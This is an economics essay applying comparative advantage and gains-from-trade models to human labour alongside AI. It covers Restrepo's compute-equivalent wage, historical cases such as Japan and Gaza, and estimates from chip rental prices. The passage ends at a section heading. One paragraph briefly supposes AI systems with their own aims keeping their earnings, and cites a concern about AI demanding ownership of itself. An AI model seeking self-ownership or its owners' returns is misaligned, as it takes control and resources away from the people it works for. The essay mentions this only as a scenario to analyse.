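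In 2000, imports made up 7 per cent of American spending, so λ was 0.93. At an elasticity of 5, 0.93 to the power of one-fifth is 0.986, and the gain is 1.4 per cent of income. At an elasticity of 10, it is 0.7 per cent. *Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) applies the formula to 40 countries in 2008, using an elasticity of 5. The gain was 1.5 per cent in Brazil, 1.7 per cent in Japan and 1.8 per cent in the United States, but 7.6 per cent in Slovakia, 8.0 per cent in Ireland and 8.1 per cent in Hungary. These results imply that Americans spent about 91 per cent of their money on domestic goods and Hungarians about 66 per cent.

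Differences between countries in the estimated gains are more informative than the levels, which depend heavily on how much detail the model includes. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare divided each economy into many sectors, the average gain rose from 4.4 to 15.3 per cent. Canada's rose from 3.8 to 17.4 per cent and Belgium's from 7.5 to 32.7. Levchenko and Zhang found that formulas that omit differences between sectors can understate the gains by as much as two-thirds. An economy may import little overall and still depend on imports for a few things it makes very badly. But part of the increase comes from assuming that people always spend a fixed share of their income on each sector, which makes the estimated loss from ending trade enormous if a country can hardly produce one of them. Adding trade in parts and materials raised the average further, to about 27 per cent in one version.

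So small countries gain more relative to their income, but they don't necessarily get most of the total gain. Suppose a huge country and a small one trade only with each other and trade balances, with each importing goods worth 100. When imports are a tiny part of a country's income, its gain under the formula is about the value of its imports divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 5, the huge country would gain about 20. If the small country spent 66 per cent of its income on its own goods, as Hungary did, it would gain about 23. Its gain would be 8 per cent of its income, while the huge country's would be a negligible share of its own, but the small country would get only 54 per cent of the total. Even if it spent just a tenth of its income on its own goods, it would get only about two-thirds.

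In the ranked list, by contrast, England took 94 per cent of the gain from a partner 100 times its size. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about the small country's best goods. On the list, Germans can make any English good with at most four times the labour the English need, which limits what they will pay for it. Some of the models behind the formula assume that no two countries can make the same good. Others allow a small country to be better than its partner by an unlimited margin at a few goods. The large country has no tolerable substitute for those goods, so it keeps gaining from them however large it becomes. Whether a small economy gets nearly all of the gain or only a little over half therefore depends on how well its partner could do without its goods. Published estimates based on the formula cannot settle this, because the model assumes the answer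 before any data are entered.

### Japan after 1859

The formula estimates what would happen if trade stopped. A few countries have gone from almost no trade to open trade, or the reverse, and Japan is the best-documented example. Its rulers closed the country in 1639, except to one Dutch ship a year, at a small island in Nagasaki harbour, and a handful of Chinese vessels. By the mid-1840s Japan exported about 1.2 cents' worth of goods per person a year. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan agreed to a treaty in 1858, and its ports opened on 4 July 1859. Western governments forced it to keep tariffs at or below 5 per cent. By the early 1870s imports per head had increased a hundredfold.

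Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, used this episode to test whether a country exports goods that were relatively cheap there before trade and imports goods that were relatively expensive, as the theory predicts. They valued Japan's exports and imports at its pre-trade prices and found the predicted pattern in every year they examined.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, then estimated the gain as the extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, at the prices of those years, to afford what it could have consumed with trade. To estimate what Japan would have traded in the early 1850s, they used trade figures from the late 1860s to the mid-1870s, before foreign machinery had transformed Japanese industry. They valued the imports and exports at autarky prices and subtracted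 the exports from the imports. If costs were constant, as in Mill's example, the difference would be exactly the gain. If silk and tea became more costly to produce as farmers grew more of them, the true gain would be smaller. The result, 8 to 9 per cent of GDP, is therefore an upper limit.

An earlier estimate by the economist J. Richard Huber was far larger. Huber looked mainly at how much the prices of important goods had changed and suggested that real income might have risen by as much as 65 per cent. By one estimate that Bernhofen and Brown cite, Japan's terms of trade improved by a factor of about 2.8 in the six years after it opened. But a country gains from better prices only on what it trades. If it exports 5 per cent of its output, and those exports buy 2.8 times as much of the imported goods as the same resources could have produced at home, it gives up goods worth 5 per cent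 of output for imports worth 14 per cent, a gain of 9 per cent of output.

Japan's prices moved a long way towards those of its much larger trading partners, but not all the way. Around 1830, woollen and worsted cloth cost between two and a half and almost five times as much in Japan as in the Chinese port of Canton. After Japan opened to trade, camlets, a kind of worsted cloth, still cost 65 per cent more there than in Canton. This fits a small economy that buys at outside prices plus the cost of getting goods to its ports. It is weaker evidence that Japan's partners gained little. Bernhofen and Brown assumed that Japan was too small to influence world prices, which the historical record supports, but they measured only Japan's gains. Without an estimate of what British cloth-makers or European silk-buyers gained, we can't calculate Japan's share of the total gains from its own gain of 8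 to 9 per cent.

### Two economies that stopped trading

President Thomas Jefferson banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports from December 1807 to March 1809. In *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005), the economic historian Douglas Irwin used monthly prices to estimate that the ban cost the country about 5 per cent of its 1807 income, when exports were about 13 per cent of income. The loss was smaller than the value of exports because some trade continued and Americans began making goods they had previously imported.

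American prices moved away from prices abroad, as expected when a country is cut off from trade. Farm goods that American producers could no longer export became cheaper at home, and imports became more expensive. But the United States was a major supplier of raw cotton to Britain, so its absence could also raise prices abroad, and it was not clearly a small economy in the economist's sense. Irwin's figure covers only the American loss, so comparing the two countries' gains from trade would require an equivalent estimate for Britain.

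Gaza is much closer to the textbook small economy. Before Israel tightened its restrictions in 2007, Gaza bought most of its imports from or through Israel, an economy many times its size with which it shared a currency and a tariff system, so outside prices largely determined Gaza's own. In *When Trade Stops* (2015), Haggay Etkes and Assaf Zimring studied the blockade up to 2010, using the West Bank to estimate how Gaza would have fared without it. They found that welfare fell by 14 to 27 per cent on average.

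The loss is proportionally larger than the American one, as the theory predicts for a smaller economy that depended more on trade. But the blockade also kept out fuel and materials that Gaza's factories needed, smugglers brought in other goods through tunnels at high prices, and a war in the winter of 2008–09 destroyed homes and businesses. Comparing Gaza with the West Bank can't fully separate these effects from the loss of ordinary trade. The study also doesn't measure what Israeli firms and consumers lost. That loss was probably a tiny proportion of Israeli income, but the calculation with the home-spending formula showed that a tiny proportion of a large income can still be a substantial part of the total gain.

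## Humans as the small economy

A small economy's share of the gains from trade depends on how well its larger partner could do without it. If an AI sector (all AI systems and the compute they run on) could do all human work, it would have a substitute for anything people might sell it.

Each substitute would use compute, the chips and energy that AI systems need to do work. Suppose AI needs 1 unit of compute to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour, and 4 units to do what a nurse does. The AI sector then gives up 4 hours of bookkeeping for every hour of nursing it does, and this ratio is its autarky price. If the AI sector is large enough to do some of both jobs, price pinning applies, and an hour of human nursing also sells for as much as 4 hours of bookkeeping. People therefore sell their work for the value of the compute it saves.

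### An economy that runs on people and compute

Restrepo builds a model of a whole economy on this idea. People can do a task, AI can do it, or they can share it. If people spend *L* hours on a task and AI systems spend *Q* units of compute, the amount of work done is

*L* + *Q*/α,

where α is the compute that AI needs to match one hour of human work. If α is infinite, AI can't do the task at all. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every task. AI could then do any job, though using it might still be a waste of compute.

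Compute in the model includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires. Restrepo extends the assumption to social work such as therapy, arguing that an AI therapist that is always available and knows every detail of a patient's life could make up for its lack of a human touch. Such work has a high but finite α. The results below depend on this assumption, which readers will reject if they think some patients would refuse an AI therapist no matter how good it was.

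The model also assumes constant returns, so doubling all the work done doubles output. In the model, compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. According to Restrepo, the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 now.

A type of work is a "bottleneck" if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work or its value does too. Food and energy production are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if output can grow without limit while both its amount and its value stay bounded, as might be true of crafts, hospitality or literature. The term "bottleneck" can mislead. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin recall that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented it wanted a different word, because they used "bottleneck"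 for the part of a job that AI can't yet do.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so an hour of that work would keep rising in value. At some point it would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and someone would use the compute instead.

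This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one of the two countries to specialise, although it is often taken to mean that AI should do some tasks and people the others. In slides titled *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo considers an AI sector that makes only bread while people make only wine. Bread would become ever more plentiful while the supply of wine stood still, so it would be worth moving some compute into wine. A footnote in the paper describes a big enough AI country as "the large country producing both goods and pinning their relative prices". Germany also produced both goods when it kept weaving cloth while importing it from England.

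### The compute-equivalent wage

Once AI does some of every task, an hour of human work has the same effect on output as α extra units of compute. We can therefore convert all human work into compute and add it to the real thing:

output = *A* × (compute + compute-equivalent of all human work).

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Under constant returns, it settles at a fixed value regardless of how much compute there is. In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output. For the task they can do that would take AI the most compute, this is *A* × α, the value of the compute needed to do the same work. This is called the compute-equivalent wage.

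In a small example, 100 bookkeepers and 100 nurses each work one hour and can't do each other's jobs. Output is the square root of the product of bookkeeping hours and nursing hours, so people spend half their income on each. AI needs 1 unit of compute for an hour of bookkeeping and 4 for an hour of nursing.

| Units of compute | Bookkeeper's pay | Nurse's pay | Total wages | Income of compute owners |
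|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 106 | 35 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 125 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 125 | 2,500 |

Without AI, an hour of nursing trades for an hour of bookkeeping. The first 300 units of compute all go into bookkeeping, where AI has its comparative advantage. As bookkeeping becomes plentiful, nursing becomes more valuable, until an hour of it buys 4 hours of bookkeeping. Beyond 300 units, using some compute for nursing is worthwhile too. *A* is then 0.25, so a bookkeeper earns 1 × 0.25 and a nurse earns 4 × 0.25. Adding more compute doesn't change either wage.

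As a group, people now export nursing and import bookkeeping at the AI sector's autarky price. Their combined income has risen by a quarter, but nurses earn twice as much as before and bookkeepers half as much. If the bookkeepers could retrain, all 200 people would become nurses and total wages would reach 200. So the gain depends heavily on how many people can do the work that takes AI the most compute.

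If AI became equally more efficient at both jobs, nobody's pay would fall. Suppose both took half as much compute. A nurse's hour would save half as many units, but each unit would be worth double because it would produce twice as much. Econlib warns that cheaper compute would lower the floor under wages, then argues that the physical limits of transistors may keep compute from getting too cheap. Wages in this example don't depend on those limits, because the goods workers buy would get cheaper at the same rate as compute. But if only AI's nursing improved, until an hour's worth took 1 unit, the AI sector would have the same autarky price as people did without AI. Both wages would return to 0.50, and the gain from trade would disappear.

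AI may never take over some supplementary work, but that wouldn't make the work well paid. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing this work because so many of them do it that its price is too low to justify using compute. If the price rose far enough, AI would start doing the work. People in these jobs therefore earn less than the compute-equivalent wage, though their employment could be stable for a long time.

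### Before AI can do everything

The table assumes that AI can do both jobs from the start and is limited only by compute. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition and shows that total wages rise throughout, even though certain workers earn less as AI takes over some of their tasks.

The alternative is an algorithm-binding transition, in which compute is plentiful and AI takes over each task as soon as it is able to. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute but AI can't yet nurse. Bookkeeping becomes so abundant that a nurse earns about 5.0, ten times the pay before AI, while a bookkeeper earns only 0.05. Total wages reach about 507. Once AI can nurse, a nurse's pay drops to 1.00 and total wages to 125, even though output rises from about 1,005 to 2,625.

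Restrepo proves that in this kind of transition, a group of workers' pay always drops when AI becomes able to do the last task open to them. Until then, they earn a premium for doing something the rest of the economy badly needs and can't get elsewhere. Price pinning gives the small economy the best terms available from a partner that can make both goods, but a partner that wants the small economy's export and can't make it will pay more. In the example, people as a group are best off just before AI can do everything, and comparing wages before AI with wages long afterwards would miss the fall in between.

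### Leaving for the no-AGI zone

In the example, a bookkeeper and a nurse who moved together to Restrepo's no-AGI zone would produce 1 unit of output, as they did before AI. Outside the zone they earn 0.25 and 1.00, or 1.25 in total. This is an instance of the paper's Proposition 6, that total wages are never lower than before AI.

The table's conclusion holds for any compute requirements. Total wages equal 100 times the ordinary average of the two requirements divided by their geometric average, which is the square root of their product. For requirements of 1 and 4, that is 100 × 2.5/2, or 125. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric average, so total wages can't fall below 100, and they equal 100 only if both jobs take AI the same amount of compute.

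Restrepo's argument requires the group that leaves to have every skill in its usual proportion. Bookkeepers can't produce anything without nurses, and a nurse can earn 1.00 in the AI economy. A nurse and a bookkeeper in the zone would together make exactly 1.00, so matching the nurse's outside pay would leave nothing for the bookkeeper. So the people who lose from AI can't protect themselves by leaving. The nurses' gain of 50 could cover the bookkeepers' loss of 25, but only through a tax or some other transfer.

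The result also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Benzell called the picture behind it naive, comparing it to a forest where anyone can always cut wood. A powerful AI, Benzell said, might already have taken the wood. Fradkin called the idea that people could simply recreate their old economy "a ridiculous argument". Benzell added that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive once AI offered a better return. The model can't show this because compute is its only form of capital.

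The proposition does follow from its assumptions, so these objections are to the assumptions themselves. Both economists still thought wages would probably rise. Benzell gave about a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave about 80 per cent. Reading the paper changed Benzell's estimate by about one percentage point.

### A guaranteed trade and a guaranteed living

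Economists and AI researchers were already debating this in public. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, and republished the essay two years later as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. His argument depends on the scarcity of compute, which AI needs and people don't. However fast companies build chips, compute is limited at any moment, so using it for one task means giving up another.

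Smith imagines that a gigaflop of compute could produce \$1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or \$2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces \$200. It makes sense to use the compute for engineering and let the human see patients. In Restrepo's model, the doctor's pay could then rise to the value of the compute the doctor saves. The doctor does a fifth of the AI's medical work and so saves a fifth of a gigaflop, worth \$400 in engineering. If higher demand doubled the price of medicine, a gigaflop would earn \$2,000 in either job. AI would begin to see patients, and the doctor's pay would stop rising at \$400 as long as the value of engineering stayed the same.

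Smith is more optimistic, and expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit as AI makes society richer. In Restrepo's basic model it doesn't, because each unit of compute produces the same *A* however much compute there is. Total income grows with the amount of compute, but wages level off. Wages can keep rising in an extended version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research. New knowledge multiplies the output of both people and compute, which raises the compute-equivalent wage. That increase would come from better technology rather than better terms of trade.

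Smith claimed only that plentiful, well-paid work was possible, and warned that this might not happen if AI bid up the price of the energy people need. Smith later republished the essay as a case for laws to keep data centres from taking too much energy and land.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, later built an online tool that divides work between humans and AIs. It shows that human work still raises total output when AI is much better at everything. Charles Dillon replied in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but doesn't ensure that anyone can live on the pay. Krier had already acknowledged that it would not be enough on its own for people to flourish.

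Dillon points out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, even though they too have a comparative advantage in something. Dillon argues that if AI workers were cheap enough and easy enough to multiply, the market price of human labour should in theory approach zero. Proposition 6 shows that total wages can't approach zero as long as compute and labour are the only scarce resources, so the claim holds only if some other necessity is scarce, such as land for growing food.

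Some workers' pay can still fall close to zero without any such shortage. If nursing took AI 100 times as much compute as bookkeeping, rather than 4 times, total wages would rise to 505. Nurses would earn 5.00, while bookkeepers would earn 0.05, a tenth of their pay before AI. A wider gap between the two compute requirements increases the gain from trade, but it also increases the loss for anyone who can do only the job that needs less compute. Dillon proposes supporting people by means other than wages, such as a basic income or a direct share in AI profits.

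In *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, Dillon models the labour market to test whether a shortage of compute would protect jobs. The model covers only cognitive work and assumes that employers use AI for any task it can do more cheaply than a human. In one scenario, employment is 28 per cent below its baseline in 2030. In a faster one, hardly any human workers remain by 2034, and AI's cognitive work still uses much less compute than is available. Dillon concludes that a shortage of compute will protect human jobs only if many extremely valuable tasks need enormous amounts of it.

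The numbers are not very reliable as forecasts. Dillon assumes by default that AI needs about 100,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) to do an hour of routine human work, and 10 billion to do an hour of frontier work. Dillon says that most of the default figures came from intuition. Krier also disputed the assumption that a job splits into separate tasks. If the tasks depend on one another, automating most of a job can make the part left to a person much more valuable.

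But the model does clarify what Smith and Dillon disagree about. Dillon's scenarios limit how much extra work people want as work gets cheaper, so spare compute has few other uses and costs little more than its chips and power. Smith expects that a richer society will always find valuable new uses for it. Restrepo's equations are consistent with Smith's view because constant returns ensure that one more unit of compute always adds to output. That is an assumption about what people will want, and the model provides no evidence for it.

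Economists were still debating in 2026 whether comparative advantage survives AI that anyone can copy freely. David Deming, a Harvard economist, argued on a podcast that even superintelligence would not end human work, and named Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, as a friendly opponent on the question. In the bookkeeping example, comparative advantage would survive any number of copies as long as they all needed compute and compute had other valuable uses. If copies cost nothing to run, there would be no opportunity cost, and human work would save nothing.

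### Who is the large country?

Restrepo's equations treat compute as a factor of production, like land or machinery, that earns income for whoever owns it. They contain no foreign population of AIs with its own income, which is what Amodei's "country of geniuses", from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, sounds like. Benzell notes that most of Restrepo's paper takes no position on households, so it doesn't specify who owns the compute.

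If compute is only an input, "humanity gains" means that total output rises, as expected when people acquire a powerful new machine. In the example, 10,000 units of compute raise output from 100 to 2,625. If all 200 workers owned equal shares of the compute, each would receive 12.5 on top of a wage, and even the bookkeepers would be about 25 times better off. Price pinning would still set wages, but it would have little effect on anyone's standard of living.

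If a small group of people owns the compute, that group is the large country, and its trading partner is everyone who lives by working. Without trade, the owners could use 10,000 units of compute to produce 2,500, which is exactly what they receive when they trade with the workers. The whole gain from trade, 25, therefore goes to the workers. The owners have gained enormously from having AI, but they would lose nothing if the workers left. Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, describes this side of price pinning. Humanity as a whole gains, but nearly all of the increase belongs to the owners, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

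If AI systems had their own aims and kept what they earned, the comparison to a foreign country would fully apply. Humanity's income would then be its wages plus the return on whatever else it still owned. In the example, people's total income would rise from 100 to 125, and the other 2,500 would belong to the AI systems. Smith assumes that humans own AI and receive its profits, but lists AI demanding ownership of itself as a concern.

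Output would also be harder to define. The model adds up everything the economy produces as if everyone valued it the same way. Fradkin observes that AI systems might value exploring space far more than people do, and Benzell read the paper as counting only what humans value. If the AI sector has its own tastes, its compute costs still limit what it will pay for an hour of nursing, but it will pay nothing unless it wants nursing or can sell it to someone who does.

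## How large the human gain would be

Price pinning can give people nearly all the gain from trade with AI and still leave them hardly better off, because the total gain may be small. The size of the gain depends on how much AI's lead over people varies from one kind of work to another. In the bookkeeping and nursing example, the gain disappeared once AI needed as little compute for nursing as for bookkeeping.

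### The gain factor

Suppose that in an hour, a person can produce one unit of software or one unit of care, while an AI system can produce 1,000 units of software or 100 units of care. The AI system gives up 10 units of software for each unit of care it provides, so its autarky price for a unit of care is 10 units of software. If the AI sector is large enough to set the trading price, a person can exchange an hour of care for 10 units of software, compared with the one unit they could have written in that hour.

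The gain factor is how many times more of the imported good an hour of work buys with trade than it could make without trade. Here it is 10. In general, if AI is *m* times as productive as a person at what people buy, and *n* times at what they sell, it gives up *m*/*n* units of the import for each unit of the export. A person makes one unit of the export in an hour, so

gain factor = AI's advantage in what people buy ÷ AI's advantage in what people sell.

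| | AI's advantage in software | AI's advantage in care | Gain factor | A person's hourly income as a share of an AI system's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1/100 |
| AI improves tenfold at both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1/1,000 |
| AI catches up in care | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |

If AI becomes ten times more productive at both jobs, the ratio of its productivity in one to its productivity in the other stays the same. The AI sector grows bigger and richer, but an hour of human care still buys 10 units of software. People gain from trade only if AI's lead over humans is larger in one job than in the other.

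As AI gets better at the work people sell, that work sells for less and people gain less from trade, even if they are as good at it as before. If AI's advantage in care rises from 100 to 200 while its advantage in software stays at 1,000, the gain factor falls from 10 to 5. If its advantage in care reaches 500, the factor is 2. At 1,000 the factor is 1, so an hour of care buys only as much software as the carer could have written in that hour.

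If AI kept improving at care until it was 10,000 times as good as a person, comparative advantage would reverse. People who could write software would sell it and buy care, again gaining by a factor of 10. Those who could only provide care would be like the bookkeepers who couldn't retrain as nurses, because an hour of their work would buy a tenth of a unit of software.

### From the gain factor to living standards

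A gain factor of 10 makes people ten times better off only if they spend their whole income on imports. Suppose a person spends half their income on software and half on care. Without trade, they make half a unit of each in an hour. With trade, they spend the whole hour on care, keep half a unit and sell the other half for 5 units of software. They end up with ten times as much software and the same amount of care.

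The bookkeeping example measured output as the square root of the product of the two quantities. By the same measure, this person's living standard is multiplied by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. More generally, it is multiplied by the gain factor raised to the power of the import's share of spending. If software took 10 per cent of spending, people would be about 1.3 times as well off, and if it took 90 per cent, about 7.9 times.

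This calculation assumes that people would buy a lot more software if it got cheaper. If they always wanted software and care in equal amounts, they would get ten-elevenths of a unit of each instead of half a unit, and would be only 1.8 times as well off.

The gain is also smaller if AI has less of a lead in producing some of the things people buy. Suppose people spend half their income on care, a quarter on software and a quarter on food, and AI is only 200 times as productive as a person at growing food. The gain factor is 10 for software but 2 for food, and living standards rise to 2.1 times their former level instead of 3.2.

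The gain factor has no finite value for goods that people couldn't make at all, such as a drug that no human team could design. People might value such a drug far more than extra software, so a calculation that includes only familiar goods can understate the gain.

The same relative gain is worth more in dollars to people who start with higher incomes. If income rises to 3.2 times its starting level, someone who lives on \$10 a day gains \$22 a day, and someone who lives on \$200 a day gains \$440. The absolute gain is also tiny compared with the output of a large AI sector. If 1,000 people trade with a million AI systems in the first row of the table, human income is about 0.001 per cent of the total, even with the gains from trade included. If AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, that share falls to 0.0001 per cent, although people can buy exactly as much as before.

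### How uneven AI progress has been

The gain factor would stay constant if the cost of every AI ability fell at the same rate. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimated that the cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with a 16- to 19-fold fall in mathematics and a 7- to 10-fold fall in games. At those rates, people's gain factor would have grown 1.6- to 2.7-fold a year if they sold the skills that the games test and bought mathematics, and shrunk at the same rate if they did the reverse.

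Other estimates also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which it fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

The timing of these falls could be bad for human workers. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given level falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Suppose AI has just learned to provide care and has been able to write software for two years. If costs followed this pattern, AI's cost of care would fall to 34 per cent of its current value over the next quarter and its cost of software to 68 per cent, so the gain factor would halve from 10 to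 5.

That example applies a pattern from exams and games to care, which may not follow it. Roodman and Bye also suggest that some of the early fall in price happens because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, then lose that premium to competition. The compute needed for the work may therefore fall more slowly than the price.

### Labour's share of income

The gain factor measures what an hour of work buys. It doesn't show how much of the economy's income goes to workers, for which Restrepo derives an upper limit. Take human compute to mean the compute that AI would need to do all human work. Once AI can do everything and there is enough compute to run it, labour's share of income is at most

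human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute).

The share equals this limit if every worker earns the compute-equivalent wage, and is lower if some do supplementary work for less. The limit falls towards zero as machine compute grows.

Restrepo counts each person as 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, based on estimates of the brain's computing power. For 8 billion people, that totals 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27. Today's computers perform only about 10^21, so the upper limit on labour's share would be above 99.9 per cent. But the paper cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would put labour's share below one part in 10^26.

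The limit could start to matter much sooner than that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a stock of AI chips equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the whole stock would perform about 10^23. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity grew at that rate from 10^23, machine compute would match human compute in about 5 to 12 years, and labour could then receive at most half of all income.

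A shrinking share doesn't require falling wages. In Restrepo's extended model, where AI also does scientific research, wages grow with knowledge, while output grows with both knowledge and compute. If compute grows at a rate *g*, then

growth of wages = *g*/β, and growth of output = *g* + *g*/β,

where β measures how much harder new discoveries become as knowledge accumulates. Suppose compute grows at 10 per cent a year and β is 2. Wages then grow at 5 per cent a year and output at 15 per cent. After about 14 years, wages have doubled and output is eight times as large, so labour's share is a quarter of what it was. If this continued, wages would keep rising for ever and the share would keep falling towards zero.

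### Pricing an hour of human work

The compute-equivalent wage in dollars is the number of chips AI would need to match one person, multiplied by the hourly rent of a chip. In mid-October, one index based on actual transactions put the rent of an H100 at \$2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was \$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026).

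| Operations a second needed to match one person | H100 chips | Hourly wage at the transaction price | Hourly wage at the advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | \$2.74 | \$3.53 |
| 10^16 | 10 | \$27 | \$35 |
| 10^17 | 100 | \$274 | \$353 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | \$2,740 | \$3,530 |

The rows cover the full range of brain estimates that Restrepo uses. The figures run from less than the US federal minimum wage to more than almost anyone earns. Whether the lowest would be enough to live on depends on food and housing prices.

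Using newer chips makes little difference. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at \$9.52 an hour in late November. AI 2027 uses a figure of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for that generation, which would put the price of 10^15 operations a second at about \$3.80 an hour. Posted prices vary more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of \$5.45 an hour for the newest chips and \$1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and some weaker models. But even a threefold error in the price is small compared with the thousandfold range in the brain estimates.

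A bigger problem is that estimates of the brain's computing power are only a stand-in for the compute AI would use, because AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computing power than a person's brain has, and AI might need much more than a brain's worth to be a good nurse.

Some figures for existing AI agents are much lower. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's finding that each chip in its GB300 system can run 57.5 coding agents at once. The system uses B300 chips, which EconoTimes priced at \$10.85 an hour, so an hour of one agent's time costs about 19 cents in compute. Nvidia's older H200 could run only 1.4 agents per chip. Operations per second are a poor guide to how much work a chip can do, since the newer chip runs 41 times as many agents although its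 generation has only about 2.5 times the raw speed.

If an agent did as much in an hour as a programmer, the compute-equivalent wage for programming would be 19 cents an hour. But an agent may do much more than that, or fail at the task altogether. And people would earn the compute-equivalent wage for the work that takes AI the most compute, which is unlikely to be the coding that agents already do well. The estimates for an hour of human work run from 19 cents to more than \$3,500, a nearly 20,000-fold range that is too wide to support a confident prediction of either high or low wages.

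The rent of a chip would also change if AI could do all human work. In the bookkeeping and nursing example, with 10,000 units of compute, a unit was worth 0.05 when AI could only keep books and 0.25 once it could also nurse. Today's rents may similarly be low because there is still much work that AI can't do.

The human gains could also fall to nothing. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models an economy with a limited number of problems for AI to work on. If there is more compute than problems, some goes unused and its rental price drops to zero. When AI can also work without human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If every problem still needs a person to exercise judgement or take responsibility, all the income goes to labour instead.

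Whether there is a glut of compute depends on the cost of turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, including supplying data and checking the result. Suppose AI solves 80 per cent of problems and each solution is worth \$1. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, businesses keep finding new ones until compute is scarce again and earns 50 cents per problem attempted. If preparing one costs 80 cents or more, businesses won't prepare new ones, and any existing glut persists.

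Compute is becoming plentiful fast enough to make this a practical concern. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or as many as 8 billion with a cheaper model. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to employ them all.

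### Cheaper compute and lower compute requirements

AI can become cheaper when a unit of compute costs less or when a task needs less compute. Both changes reduce the compute-equivalent wage in dollars, but they have different effects on what people can buy. The table below starts from a gain factor of 10 and a wage of \$27.40, which corresponds to 10^16 operations a second at the transaction price. The price of software in each row is the cost of the compute needed to write it.

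| What changes | Hourly wage for care | Units of software an hour of care buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$27.40 | 10 |
| Compute costs half as much | \$13.70 | 10 |
| Care needs half as much compute | \$13.70 | 5 |
| Software needs half as much compute | \$27.40 | 20 |
| Both need half as much compute | \$13.70 | 10 |

When compute gets cheaper, the carer loses buying power only over things whose prices don't also fall, such as land. When care alone comes to need less compute, the carer's wage falls but the price of software doesn't. The gain factor reflects this difference because it depends on how much compute each kind of work needs, not on the price of compute.

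In 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent as demand for AI agents soared, while the cost of a given AI ability kept falling. Over longer periods compute has become cheaper, but Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given ability has fallen six times as fast. That implies that the price of compute fell only about 1.5-fold a year, against 13-fold for the ability. Most of the fall in the cost of an ability must therefore have come from other sources, such as more efficient models, better use of each chip and thinner profit margins. Li's figures show some of this. In the year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, so the same raw computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents.

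In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so some of the 13-fold fall in prices may reflect subsidies from investors rather than better technology.

If the cost of AI care fell 13-fold a year and rents stayed the same, a compute-equivalent wage of \$27.40 would fall to \$2.11 after one year and 16 cents after two. If the price of everything people buy fell equally fast, 16 cents would then buy as much as \$27.40 had at the start. But if those prices fell only 5-fold a year, the wage for an hour of care would buy less than a sixth as much after two years as it had at the start.

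## Who buys human work, and whether AI is a partner or a rival

The gain factor assumes that people can sell as much work as they like for the value of the compute it saves. They can do so only if buyers want more of the work than people can supply and AI does the rest. Germany met both conditions in the cloth example, but buyers of human work may not always meet them.

### Three kinds of demand

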